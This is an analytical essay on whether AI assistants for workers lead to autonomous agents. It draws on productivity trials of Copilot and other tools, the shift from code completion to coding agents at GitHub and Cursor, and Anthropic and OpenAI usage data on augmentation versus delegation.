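Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics to show that design matters. The first guides an untrained person through each repair, until its developers can replace that person with a robot. This tool makes mechanics' training worthless even while people still do the physical work. The second helps a trained mechanic diagnose faults, suggests tests and completes the paperwork. It extends what mechanics can do, though it may also help beginners compete with experienced colleagues. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with few experts to displace.

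The three tools may differ less in how they affect the pressure to build autonomous AI. The second tool learns from cases experienced mechanics handled, and a developer could use the same records to train the first. Acemoglu and colleagues recognize this danger and object to firms that train AI on their employees' work and then no longer need those employees. New work can also be automated later. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and automation now threatens many of them.

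Acemoglu and colleagues offer several explanations for why they see so few pro-worker tools if such tools are so useful. Managers may automate to weaken a union or to keep more of the profit. Developers build what those managers buy, and the largest AI firms have organized their businesses around automation. Many researchers also regard AGI as the highest goal of their field, and anyone who expects it soon has little reason to spend years on tools for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues think AGI is distant, an assumption that looks much less safe in December 2026 than it did in February. They also admit that the evidence of neglect is anecdotal and that pro-worker tools may be less profitable.

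They propose nine policies:

1. Use public spending on health care and education to encourage AI that supports staff.
2. Build expertise in AI within government.
3. Direct research grants towards AI that works well with people.
4. Hold competitions, with prizes for the best tools.
5. Tax the hiring and training of people no more heavily than investment in equipment and software.
6. Enforce competition law against dominant AI firms.
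7. Give workers a say in how employers use AI.
8. Protect people's expertise from unpaid use as training data.
9. Loosen licensing rules that stop less qualified workers from doing more with AI.

US government insurance programs paid $2.1 trillion for health care in 2023, so their rules could affect what hospitals buy. Federal spending on AI research is far smaller, at nearly $3 billion a year, or about five days of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026.

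### Fertilizer, cash machines and the iPhone

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, objects that a tool's effect on workers depends on the economy around it. Fertilizer automates nothing and makes farm workers more productive. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Cash machines automated part of a bank teller's job, yet they made branches more worthwhile and helped teller employment. Teller employment fell later, when the iPhone let customers bank without visiting a branch, although nobody designed the iPhone to imitate a teller.

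The worked example supports this objection. The assistant raises the hours of human work from 100 to 150 when the elasticity is 2, but cuts them to about 82 when it is 0.5. Whether the assistant can also raise the gain from automating depends on the elasticity and the agent's cost, and nobody can learn either by examining the assistant.

Tadepalli acknowledges that the framework of Acemoglu and colleagues allows for such effects, but finds that their rhetoric does not match it. One of their examples is a US patent office tool that searches for earlier inventions similar to a new one. They tentatively call it pro-worker because examiners may use the time it saves for harder analysis, but admit that it may only save labour. A government that funded the tool as pro-worker AI would have to know in advance how the office would use the saved time.

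The critique also applies to technologies that create new tasks, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider safe. The iPhone created new tasks, such as writing apps, but it also put bank tellers out of work. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. This is good evidence that economies create new work over long periods, but it doesn't help predict which tools will create it or who will get it.

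Tadepalli's argument goes too far if it concludes that design doesn't matter. An airline has to keep training mechanics if its AI requires a trained one, but not if its AI can direct anyone to do the work, and an airline that stops training them may find it hard to go back. Design also determines whether an assistant collects the records that could train a replacement, and whether it makes agents easier to check. But the same design can serve different ends. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an assistant that guides cleaners through their work, and suspect that it differs little technically from the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers.

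Tadepalli sorts the nine policies into two groups. Those in the first, public purchasing, research grants and prizes, are meant to change the technology and require someone to identify pro-worker tools in advance. Those in the second, taxes, competition law, a say for workers, protection of expertise and licensing reform, change the incentives to automate. Tadepalli considers the second group coherent but would call it redistribution. The second of the nine policies, building expertise in government, appears in neither group.

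The groups differ in how they affect the pressure to build autonomous AI. A grant for a better assistant may improve a model that also powers agents, whereas a lower tax on labour makes replacing people less profitable whatever tool the firm uses. In the example without an assistant, if the firm made the same quantity, cutting the cost of labour by 10% would reduce the gain from a $30 agent by 20% but the gain from a $10 agent by only 12%, so the policy has less effect as agents get cheaper.

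## 2021 to 2025: what AI assistants did for workers, and whether they led to agents

The task model needs real-world data on how much an assistant raises a worker's output and what an agent costs. Researchers have run trials to measure the effect on output since employers began buying AI assistants in the early 2020s. The cost of an agent changed when companies that sold assistants began selling agents too, though people dispute whether the assistants helped lead to the agents.

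### From completing code to doing the task

GitHub developed Copilot with OpenAI, whose Codex model produced the suggestions. When the preview opened in June 2021, GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said that hundreds of the company's developers used it every day and that it might become a paid product. It went on general sale a year later. GitHub added a chat window in 2023 and, in October 2024, announced Copilot Edits, the "edit" mode that changes several files at once.

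Agent mode followed in February 2025 and let Copilot check the results of its own code and keep correcting errors until it had finished the task. GitHub pointed out that users would no longer have to copy errors between windows. Three months later, GitHub released a preview of a coding agent that works in the background, and on 25 September it made the agent available to all paying subscribers (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent is now generally available*, 2025). By spring 2026, GitHub was writing that "agentic usage is becoming the default" (GitHub, 2026).

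Each version automated a step that users of the previous one did by hand. This is consistent with assistants making people want agents, but it would also have happened if GitHub simply released whatever each year's models could do.

Cursor, a code editor from the start-up Anysphere, took a similar path in less time. Four MIT classmates founded the company in 2022, according to Contrary Research. In March 2025, 2.5 times as many people used Cursor's autocompletion, called Tab, as used its agents. By April 2026, according to company data reported by InfoQ (2026), twice as many people used agents as used Tab, and agents running on remote computers wrote 35% of the changes that Cursor's engineers accepted into their own code. Some of this shift may come from new customers who came for the agents, so the figures don't show how many Tab users changed their habits. Cursor and GitHub also compete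 and have offered many of the same models, so their similar histories are not independent evidence.

### What the trials measured

The first controlled trial of Copilot ended just before the product went on sale. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server, offered them more pay for finishing faster, and gave Copilot to 45 of them at random. Thirty-five people in each group finished. They averaged 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%, though with so few people the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 89%. Three of the paper's four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

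Peng and colleagues also asked participants for the highest monthly price at which they would still want to hear about Copilot's release. The average was $27 in the group that had Copilot and $17 in the one that had only watched a short video about it. Trying Copilot seems to have made people value it more, but the researchers did not ask them about software that would do the whole task.

Later trials with programmers found smaller gains. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a trial with 96 engineers at Google, those with AI were about 21% faster, again with a wide margin of error. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research, notes that every study of a broader group of programmers has found a smaller gain than GitHub's. The largest study, at three organizations, found a gain roughly half the size of GitHub's, and less experienced programmers gained most.

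Even before Copilot appeared, a large US software company gave its customer-support workers an AI assistant, mainly over the autumn and winter of 2020–21. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in a leading economics journal in 2025) studied 5,172 of these workers, who answered technical questions by chat. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. Training places were limited, so people on the same team got access in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the change in each worker's output after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among workers who did not have it.

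Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%, and assisted workers with two months' experience did as well as unassisted workers with more than six. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. When the assistant failed, workers still did better than they had before it arrived, so they had apparently learned from it.

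Office work depends more on colleagues, and an assistant changed it less. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month trial with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Randomly selected workers got an AI tool inside the email, meeting and writing software they already used. In the second half of the trial, the 80% of this group who used the tool spent two fewer hours on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did.

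METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

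Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks in advance because programmers using AI can write longer code, or split a job into more pieces, without getting more done. Field trials that count output can therefore overstate productivity gains. But their trial did not test assistants alone, since Cursor, the main tool, already included an agent. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor before.

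The programmers' mistaken belief that AI tools sped them up may add more to the pressure to build agents than the time they lost takes away. People ask for tools they think will help them, so demand for AI can grow even when the tools slow them down.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten now took 18% less time with AI and the newcomers 4% less, though both results are compatible with a slowdown of up to 9%. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put people off too. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*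 (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and supports METR's suspicion. It estimates a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time, the kind they tended to hold back.

Newer models have made the 2025 slowdown out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 changes that people made to OpenAI's coding agent Codex (not the 2021 model of the same name) between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced what would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made those time estimates, and people who build a coding agent are probably unusually good at using one. In a METR (2026) survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group, perhaps because they knew how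 wrong such estimates had been before.

The results for the support assistant and the first Copilot are also out of date for judging current tools, but they are still the right evidence on what assistants had done for buyers before agents went on sale.

### Revenue and training data

Copilot's subscriptions helped cover the cost of running its agents. Until June 2026, a subscriber could pay the same for a quick question as for an autonomous session lasting several hours, and GitHub says it absorbed much of the extra computing cost. Customers who mainly used the cheaper features probably subsidized those who ran agents. So an established assistant business made agents cheaper for their first users. It is less clear whether the business also paid for developing agents, because Microsoft could have afforded to develop them anyway.

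Anysphere was a start-up and depended more on its customers. Contrary Research reports that its annualized revenue grew a hundredfold in the year to December 2025, and the company now trains its own agent model, Composer. But Anysphere was selling agents through Cursor for most of that year, so the total doesn't show how much revenue came from assistance.

Assistants could also have led to agents by supplying training data. The developer of the support assistant trained it on past chats labelled by outcome, and marked the ones from the client's best workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that firms may eventually try to build systems that replace such workers altogether. But these chats were records of ordinary work, so a developer of autonomous support software could have trained on them even if nobody had sold an assistant.

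An assistant creates one new kind of record, of what people do with its suggestions. It can also reduce the number of original human answers available for the next model to learn from. The best support workers wrote fewer of these answers because they followed the suggestions more and more closely.

GitHub began to use such records too late for them to explain much about its agent. It built its first models from public data and hand-made code samples, and started to train on Microsoft employees' use of Copilot only in the year or so before March 2026. On 24 April 2026, seven months after the coding agent went on general sale, GitHub extended this to individual customers who had not opted out, but not to business customers. GitHub also says it does not pass these records to outside model developers, whose models Copilot relies on heavily.

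Cursor offers better evidence for the data route. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it on which suggestions people accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns the model 0.75 points, a rejected one costs it 0.25, and making no suggestion scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for making a suggestion is

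0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. With a more complicated version of this scoring, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor then used a similar method on its agent. Cursor turns users' reactions into scores and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In one test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

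Those gains are modest. The agent inherited a training method from Tab, but there is no sign that it learned from the suggestions users accepted. Most of its ability came from other sources. For recent versions, Cursor started with Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and trained it further on code and simulated programming work, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### Connections, trust and habit

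An agent needs access to other software, which an assistant may already have. GitHub's agent takes assignments from a project's list of bugs and requests. It works inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs code automatically, and submits changes under the same rules that protect the project from human mistakes. GitHub built nearly all of this before Copilot, for programmers and ordinary software, so the agent could have used it without the assistant.

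The Model Context Protocol is a better example of this route. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 as a standard way to connect AI assistants to a company's files and other software. VentureBeat reported that GitHub's agent could use the protocol to fetch information missing from its instructions. An employer that had connected an assistant this way had already done part of the work of installing an agent.

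The effect of trust is harder to trace. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) reports that Copilot users accepted about 30% of suggestions and that the benefit grew over time. Support workers also came to follow more of their assistant's suggestions, especially those who were sceptical at first. But accepting a reply or a line of code that you can read is different from handing over a task. Someone who turns down 70% of suggestions also gets regular practice in spotting the software's mistakes, which could make them slower to trust an agent.

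METR's second experiment shows a stronger attachment to AI. One participant compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. But by then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code, so the attachment may have come from using agents rather than assistants.

### Buyers who stayed with assistants

A good assistant might also leave buyers with little reason to want an agent. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reviews companies that used Copilot as an assistant. In a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, programmers with Copilot finished tasks 42% faster. At ZoomInfo, a study of more than 400 developers found 72% satisfaction. These figures show only that some buyers had a reason to keep using an assistant, since satisfied customers can still buy an agent later. The GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues compared are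 better evidence for this possibility, because those that already used assistants gained much less from agents.

Cursor's figures are evidence against it, at least in programming. Its customers had a popular completion tool and an agent in the same editor, and within about a year the agent had more users. The office workers at the 66 firms seem more like satisfied buyers, because they saved time on email and otherwise worked as before. But the trial only tested an assistant, so we don't know how many would have preferred to delegate work to an agent.

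Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026), an analyst's overview, also questions whether everyone will move from assistance to delegation, and predicts that nurses and programmers will adopt different forms of AI. One likely reason is the harm mistakes can do. The software company left the final decision to its support workers partly to keep wrong answers from reaching customers. Its assistant made no suggestion when it had too little training data for a situation, and an agent working alone would have needed somewhere to send those cases. In programming, automatic tests make mistakes easier to catch, which may be why delegation spread early there.

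Price is another reason. Since June 2026, Copilot subscribers have paid for agent sessions by how much text the model processes, while every plan still includes code completions. A programmer who is happy with completions can keep paying $10 a month, but heavy use of agents may cost far more. Customers did not see this difference before the change, so some of the demand for agents in 2025 and early 2026 came from people who were not paying the full cost.

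### Would agents have come anyway?

GitHub released agent mode more than three and a half years after programmers began using the Copilot preview, and the support assistant is even older. So assistants alone did not produce useful agents while the models were weak. Better models might have done so without assistants, since the models Copilot users could choose from when agent mode appeared came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had developed them for many purposes.

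Competition probably affected the timing too. OpenAI announced its coding agent only days before GitHub announced its own, according to Neowin's *Microsoft takes on OpenAI Codex with the new GitHub Copilot coding agent*. GitHub had already shown an early version of its agent in February, so it was not simply reacting to OpenAI. Several companies were building the same product at once, as we would expect if the models had just become good enough.

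But the models depended partly on the assistants. OpenAI had been selling ChatGPT subscriptions for more than two years when it released its coding agent. Without assistants, it would have had to replace that money or spend less on the models. Better models alone therefore may not explain agents, because revenue from assistants may have paid for some of the improvement.

Researchers could measure the effect on demand by returning to the trial at the 66 firms, which gave the office assistant to randomly chosen workers. They could offer everyone in the trial the same agent at the same price and compare how many in each group used it. If 30% of the workers who had been given the assistant used the agent, against 20% of the others, the assistant would have raised uptake by ten percentage points. If uptake were lower among those given the assistant, it would have reduced the demand for agents.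 The test would work only if many people in the comparison group had not started using another assistant since the trial, which becomes less likely every year.

Assistants' effect on the supply of agents is harder to test, because nobody can rerun the industry's history without assistants. A developer could test whether data from its assistant helps by training the same agent twice, once with that data and once without. To test the effect of revenue, researchers would need company accounts showing which work on agents depended on income from assistants, and they would still have to guess how much of that work investors would have funded instead.

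## 2025 to 2026: what usage records show about assistance and delegation

Until someone runs that kind of experiment, most evidence on whether people move from assistance to delegation comes from companies that sell both. Anthropic and OpenAI can see what millions of users ask for and in which product. Outsiders can't read the conversations, and both companies benefit if customers believe everyone is moving to agents.

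### How Anthropic sorts conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of studies, began in February 2025 with a study by Handa and colleagues. In that study, Claude sorted conversations from free and individual paid accounts into five patterns. Two count as automation. In "directive" conversations, the user gives Claude a task such as reformatting a document, and in "feedback loops", the user does things like report errors until a program runs. The other three, which count as augmentation, are refining a draft together, asking for an explanation and having Claude check work.

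Automation in this sense is much broader than autonomous AI. A request to reformat one page counts the same as a request for a complete program, although the second delegates far more. The distinction between automation and augmentation is also unclear. In June 2026 Anthropic gave a new example of a feedback loop, a form of automation, in which a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. It's hard to see how this differs from refining a draft together, which counts as augmentation. Handa and colleagues suspected that the true share of augmentation was higher than they measured, because users may rework a text after leaving the chat.

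### Four readings of the chat product

In Claude's chat product, automation overtook augmentation during 2025 and then fell behind again.

| Report | Conversations from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | 57% augmentation, 43% automation |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 47% augmentation, 49% automation |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 52% augmentation, 45% automation |
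| March 2026 | February 2026 | Augmentation slightly up again |

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the rise in automation came from directive conversations, which grew from 27% to 39% of the total in about eight months. They suggested that better models needed fewer corrections, or that users had learned to trust Claude with whole tasks. Only the second explanation would mean that practice with an assistant leads to delegation. The mix of users might also have changed.

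Part of the rise came from a change in measurement, because Appel and colleagues labelled the August conversations with a newer version of Claude than the one used for the previous report. When they relabelled the same conversations with the older version, the share classed as automation was 45% instead of 49%. That difference is as large as the fall in the automation share between August and November.

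The January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* restated the first result as 56% augmentation and 41% automation, which puts the rise in automation between January and November 2025 at about four points. Anthropic concluded that use was still shifting towards automation, but more slowly than the August figure had suggested. However, the rise is small, and a new classifier alone can produce a change of the same size.

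The March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier refined work with Claude more often than newer users did, and less often handed it jobs with little discussion. Anthropic had once suggested that experienced users would delegate more. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with higher Claude use also use it more collaboratively, even after adjusting for differences in their tasks.

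Taken at face value, these findings count against the idea that assistance leads to delegation. But experienced users who wanted to delegate may have left the chat product for an agent, and the comparison leaves out people who tried Claude and gave up on it. Anthropic also warns that the earliest users may have been different kinds of people from those who joined later.

### How a flat chat share can hide delegation

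Suppose people bring 100 tasks to a chat assistant and delegate 60 of them. When an agent goes on sale, they move 20 of the delegated tasks to it and give it 40 new ones. The chat assistant now handles 80 tasks, 40 of them delegated, so its automation share has fallen from 60% to 50%. Across both products, though, people now delegate 100 of 140 tasks, or 71%.

Something like this has happened with programming. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations fell from 40% of Claude's chat conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, according to the January 2026 report. Over the last three of those months, their share rose from 44% to 46% in the programming interface, through which customers' software sends requests to Claude. The March 2026 report describes coding as still moving from collaborative use in the chat product to more automated use through the interface. The chat product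 was also gaining casual users. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total between November and February, but casual uses such as checking sports scores are weak evidence about demand for agents.

Appel and colleagues found that 77% of business use through the interface was automation. This is partly because programs send the requests, and when a program sends Claude a thousand invoices, usually nobody is waiting to discuss each answer. In the three months to February 2026, two kinds of use at least doubled their share of this traffic. These were sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and monitoring markets and proposing trades.

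Yet the overall automation share in the interface data fell sharply over the same three months. Businesses may have started to work more collaboratively, but the drop may also reflect how the records are counted. By then, much of this traffic came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits a job into many small requests that the classifier labels separately. A programmer who delegates one feature may therefore generate dozens of records, some of which look like checking or explaining, so more delegation could lower the measured share of automation.

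### The same tasks in chat and in Claude Code

By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully showed how people used Claude, so its new edition put more weight on comparing products. On Anthropic's five-point autonomy scale, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

Anthropic compared sessions that produced the same kind of output to see whether people brought different work to Claude Code, delegated the same work more fully there, or both. About two thirds of the gap, or roughly 0.25 points, came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of work. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and for short programs the difference was 0.53 points. The blog posts are the clearest case because the requests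 were similar, yet the posts took a median of 13 rounds in one setting and a single human prompt in the other.

People use agents for jobs that an assistant can't handle, but also for work that other people still do step by step with an assistant, so the two products compete for individual tasks. It's unclear how many of those who now write a post with one prompt used to take 13 rounds. Some may never have used the chat product for writing. A single prompt can also contain pages of instructions, so the number of rounds is only a rough measure of human effort.

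In the chat product and Cowork, users often did more work when Claude did more. Anthropic matched work conversations to the occupations that normally do such tasks. In the best-paid third, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the lowest-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. So far, at least in these products, higher output from Claude on valuable work has not come with less user involvement.

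### People who delegate most

In April 2026 Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users. The company linked the answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of their sessions to compare what they expected with how they used Claude.

The people who delegated the largest share of their sessions were the most optimistic about what AI would do to their work over the next year. This held for all six aspects surveyed: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and contact with other people. The differences were largest for pay and finding a job. People who delegated more also thought AI could already do more of their work, and more of them said it had made their skills more valuable. They reported learning from AI about as often as everyone else, though people may not notice their own skills declining.

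If delegating makes people less afraid of AI, opposition to agents should weaken as agents spread, which would add to the pressure to build them. But people who are already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more. Anthropic found much the same relationship after adjusting for how long people had used Claude, but this does little to rule out that explanation, because early customers aren't necessarily enthusiasts. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US jobs, and only 12% of respondents were women. Anthropic also excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the period, so the survey could hardly have included anyone who had tried delegating, disliked it and stopped.

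The last question asked what people hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half wanted to work with AI on something meaningful or hoped that their careers would still matter. Just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Some respondents must have expressed both hopes, which are compatible because few people feel the same about every task they do.

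### OpenAI's records

OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages by what the user wants. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means having ChatGPT produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" means sharing views or feelings. In the 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 49% of messages were "asking", 40% were "doing" and 11% were "expressing", according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Among messages about work, 56% were "doing". The study nevertheless concluded that ChatGPT provides economic value through decision support, which is a form of augmentation. "Doing" is also a loose measure of delegation, because it includes drafting a letter that the user then rewrites.

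In newer figures for personal ChatGPT accounts, work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). Help with coding is down to 4.6%, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). This does not necessarily mean that people use ChatGPT less for work, because work requests could have grown in number while personal requests grew faster. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also notes that the figures exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent. If a programmer stopped pasting code into ChatGPT and gave the job to Codex, the figures would show only the drop in ChatGPT use.

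Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had access to both ChatGPT and Codex. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, they measured how many people used Codex and what share of the two products' total text output came from Codex.

| Group, four weeks to mid-June 2026 | Users active on Codex | Generated text from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
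| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The second column overstates the share of tasks people delegate, because agents write a lot of text as they work. A few heavy users also account for much of that text. Among engineers with business accounts, Codex produced 88.3% of all the text but only 26.8% of the average engineer's text, because many engineers did not use it at all. In mid-2026 most ChatGPT users had not moved to Codex, but a minority had moved a lot of work there.

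This minority grew quickly, with weekly Codex users increasing more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Users also gave it bigger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of personal users gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. An AI model estimated those times from a small sample of users who had agreed to share their data. Because so many users were new, the rise doesn't show how much any individual's habits changed.

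OpenAI's staff are the closest example of a fixed group of people moving from one product to the other. The Next Web reports that the share of staff using Codex rose from roughly 40% in August 2025 to nearly 98%, but notes that every figure comes from a company selling the product. Johnston and colleagues report that in January 2026 Codex already accounted for more than half of engineers' AI use, but almost none of the AI use by legal and recruiting staff. In departments like these, Codex's share of AI use reached about 20% by early April and 75% within a month after that.

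Long experience with ChatGPT alone had not led OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters to use agents. They started using agents when the tools had improved and the company was running training sessions to get everyone to use them. Familiarity with an assistant may have made the training more effective, but that would be hard to detect here because nearly everyone at OpenAI was familiar with one. OpenAI's staff can also use as much AI as they want, which few other employers allow.

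Outside OpenAI, companies with access to the same models differ widely in how much they use them. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the 10% of business customers that generate the most text per user with those in the middle. The top group generated 2.6 times as much per user as the middle group in January 2026 and 8.3 times as much in June. Johnston and colleagues argue that use also depends on access to files, workers' skills, managers' expectations and ways of reviewing the results, because if only the model's ability mattered, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. Past use of an assistant could affect several of these factors, but the data don't isolate its effect.

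### What businesses report and what workers want

Official surveys aren't run by companies that sell AI, but their questions are much broader. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Late in 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods and services, and the reported share jumped from about a tenth to roughly a sixth. Both headline figures count a company whose staff draft emails with a chatbot the same as one that runs agents overnight, so they show how far AI has spread but not whether delegation is replacing assistance.

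Workers in the Stanford study by Shao and colleagues favoured automating 46% of the tasks, after thinking about whether they enjoyed each one and whether they feared losing their job. Their most common reason was to free time for more valuable work.

Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much human involvement they wanted, on a five-level scale from none to essential. In 45% of the 104 occupations, the most common choice was the middle level, an equal partnership between worker and AI. Workers generally wanted more involvement than AI experts considered necessary. This suggests that many people would like to permanently delegate some tasks and share others, so assistance need not be a temporary step toward delegation.

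Few participants can have had much experience with agents in early 2025, and their answers had no consequences for them. A person who says in a survey that they want a partnership may still ask AI for a whole blog post in one prompt when they are busy. Workers' wishes also don't decide what companies build, since many of the start-ups in the study were working on tasks that employees had little desire to automate.

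### Following the same users

Usage records can show a group of people moving from assistance to delegation, as OpenAI's staff clearly did. They are weak evidence that assistance caused the move, because better models, new products and company training arrived at the same time. Most of the published figures also compare different people at different dates. If 100 long-standing users go from delegating 40% of their work to 50% while 100 newcomers join at 30%, the average stays at 40% and doesn't show the increase.

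Tracking the same users over time would solve this problem. The records would need to begin before each person first used an agent and cover every product they used afterwards, including competitors' products. In Anthropic's data alone, a programmer who switches from Copilot to Claude Code looks like a new customer who delegated from the first day. The records would also need to include people who went back to an assistant or gave up on AI, since leaving them out would make it look as if users naturally end up delegating.

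Even then, people who use an assistant heavily might have taken up agents without it. If a randomized trial like the one at the 66 firms isn't possible, researchers could compare teams that got an assistant on different dates but the same agent on the same day, as long as the employer didn't give the assistant to the most eager teams first.

Much of the necessary data already exists. Anthropic linked its survey respondents' sessions across the chat product, Cowork and Claude Code, and Johnston and colleagues could see the same person's use of ChatGPT and Codex. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed individual employees as they adopted new AI tools and found that their output rose. The same method could test whether employees who had relied more on an assistant delegated more once they had an agent.

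## 2025 to 2026: when human attention limits what AI can do

The study of Anthropic's workforce by Wilmers and colleagues also found that people could not keep up with their agents. Waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, according to the Fortune article *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Gwern predicted in 2016 that slow human approval would lead people to prefer agents. Companies where agents already do much of the work may show whether this happens and how else employers deal with the delay.

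### Why review matters more when drafting gets faster

The prediction relies on Amdahl's law, which implies that human review takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes 8 hours of drafting and 2 hours of human review. Removing review would make the job 1.25 times as fast. If an AI system then cuts drafting time tenfold, the job takes 2.8 hours, 71% of which is review, and removing review would make it 3.5 times as fast.

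The review still costs 2 hours of wages per job, so dropping it would save the firm more than before only if the firm took on more jobs.

Faster review has the opposite effect, as the last two rows of this table show.

| | Drafting | Review | Whole job | Speed-up from removing review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours | 1.25 times |
| AI drafts ten times faster | 0.8 hours | 2 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.5 times |
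| Review also gets twice as fast | 0.8 hours | 1 hour | 1.8 hours | 2.25 times |
| Review also gets ten times faster | 0.8 hours | 0.2 hours | 1 hour | 1.25 times |

If review tools improve as quickly as drafting tools, removing the reviewer speeds up the job no more than it did at the start.

A delay is also different from a shortage of reviewers. A reviewer who needs two hours per job can check four jobs in an eight-hour day. Several agents can draft at once, so this limit stays the same whether a draft takes 48 minutes or 5. The firm can meet demand for four jobs a day, but to deliver forty it has to hire nine more reviewers, shorten the review or let some work through unchecked.

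### Agents and their managers at Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. Most still worked closely with Claude, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to it. They were most willing to delegate work when they could easily check the result. One engineer compared learning to trust Claude Code to learning to trust Google Maps, using it at first only on unfamiliar routes and eventually on the daily commute. Karnofsky had used Google Maps as an example of a tool that leaves the decision to the driver, but this engineer had come to follow it without question.

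A year later, agents at Anthropic ran for six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Wilmers and colleagues counted only sessions that employees started themselves, added the time of any helper agents, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. An hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's work, so the ratio is a better measure of how much activity there is to supervise than of how much work gets done.

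If waiting for people takes up 80% of a session, an infinitely fast model would make the session only 1.25 times faster, while instant human answers would make it five times faster. But the software engineer Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent usually costs much less than an idle engineer, so an engineer might sensibly let five agents wait while dealing with another whose work is urgent.

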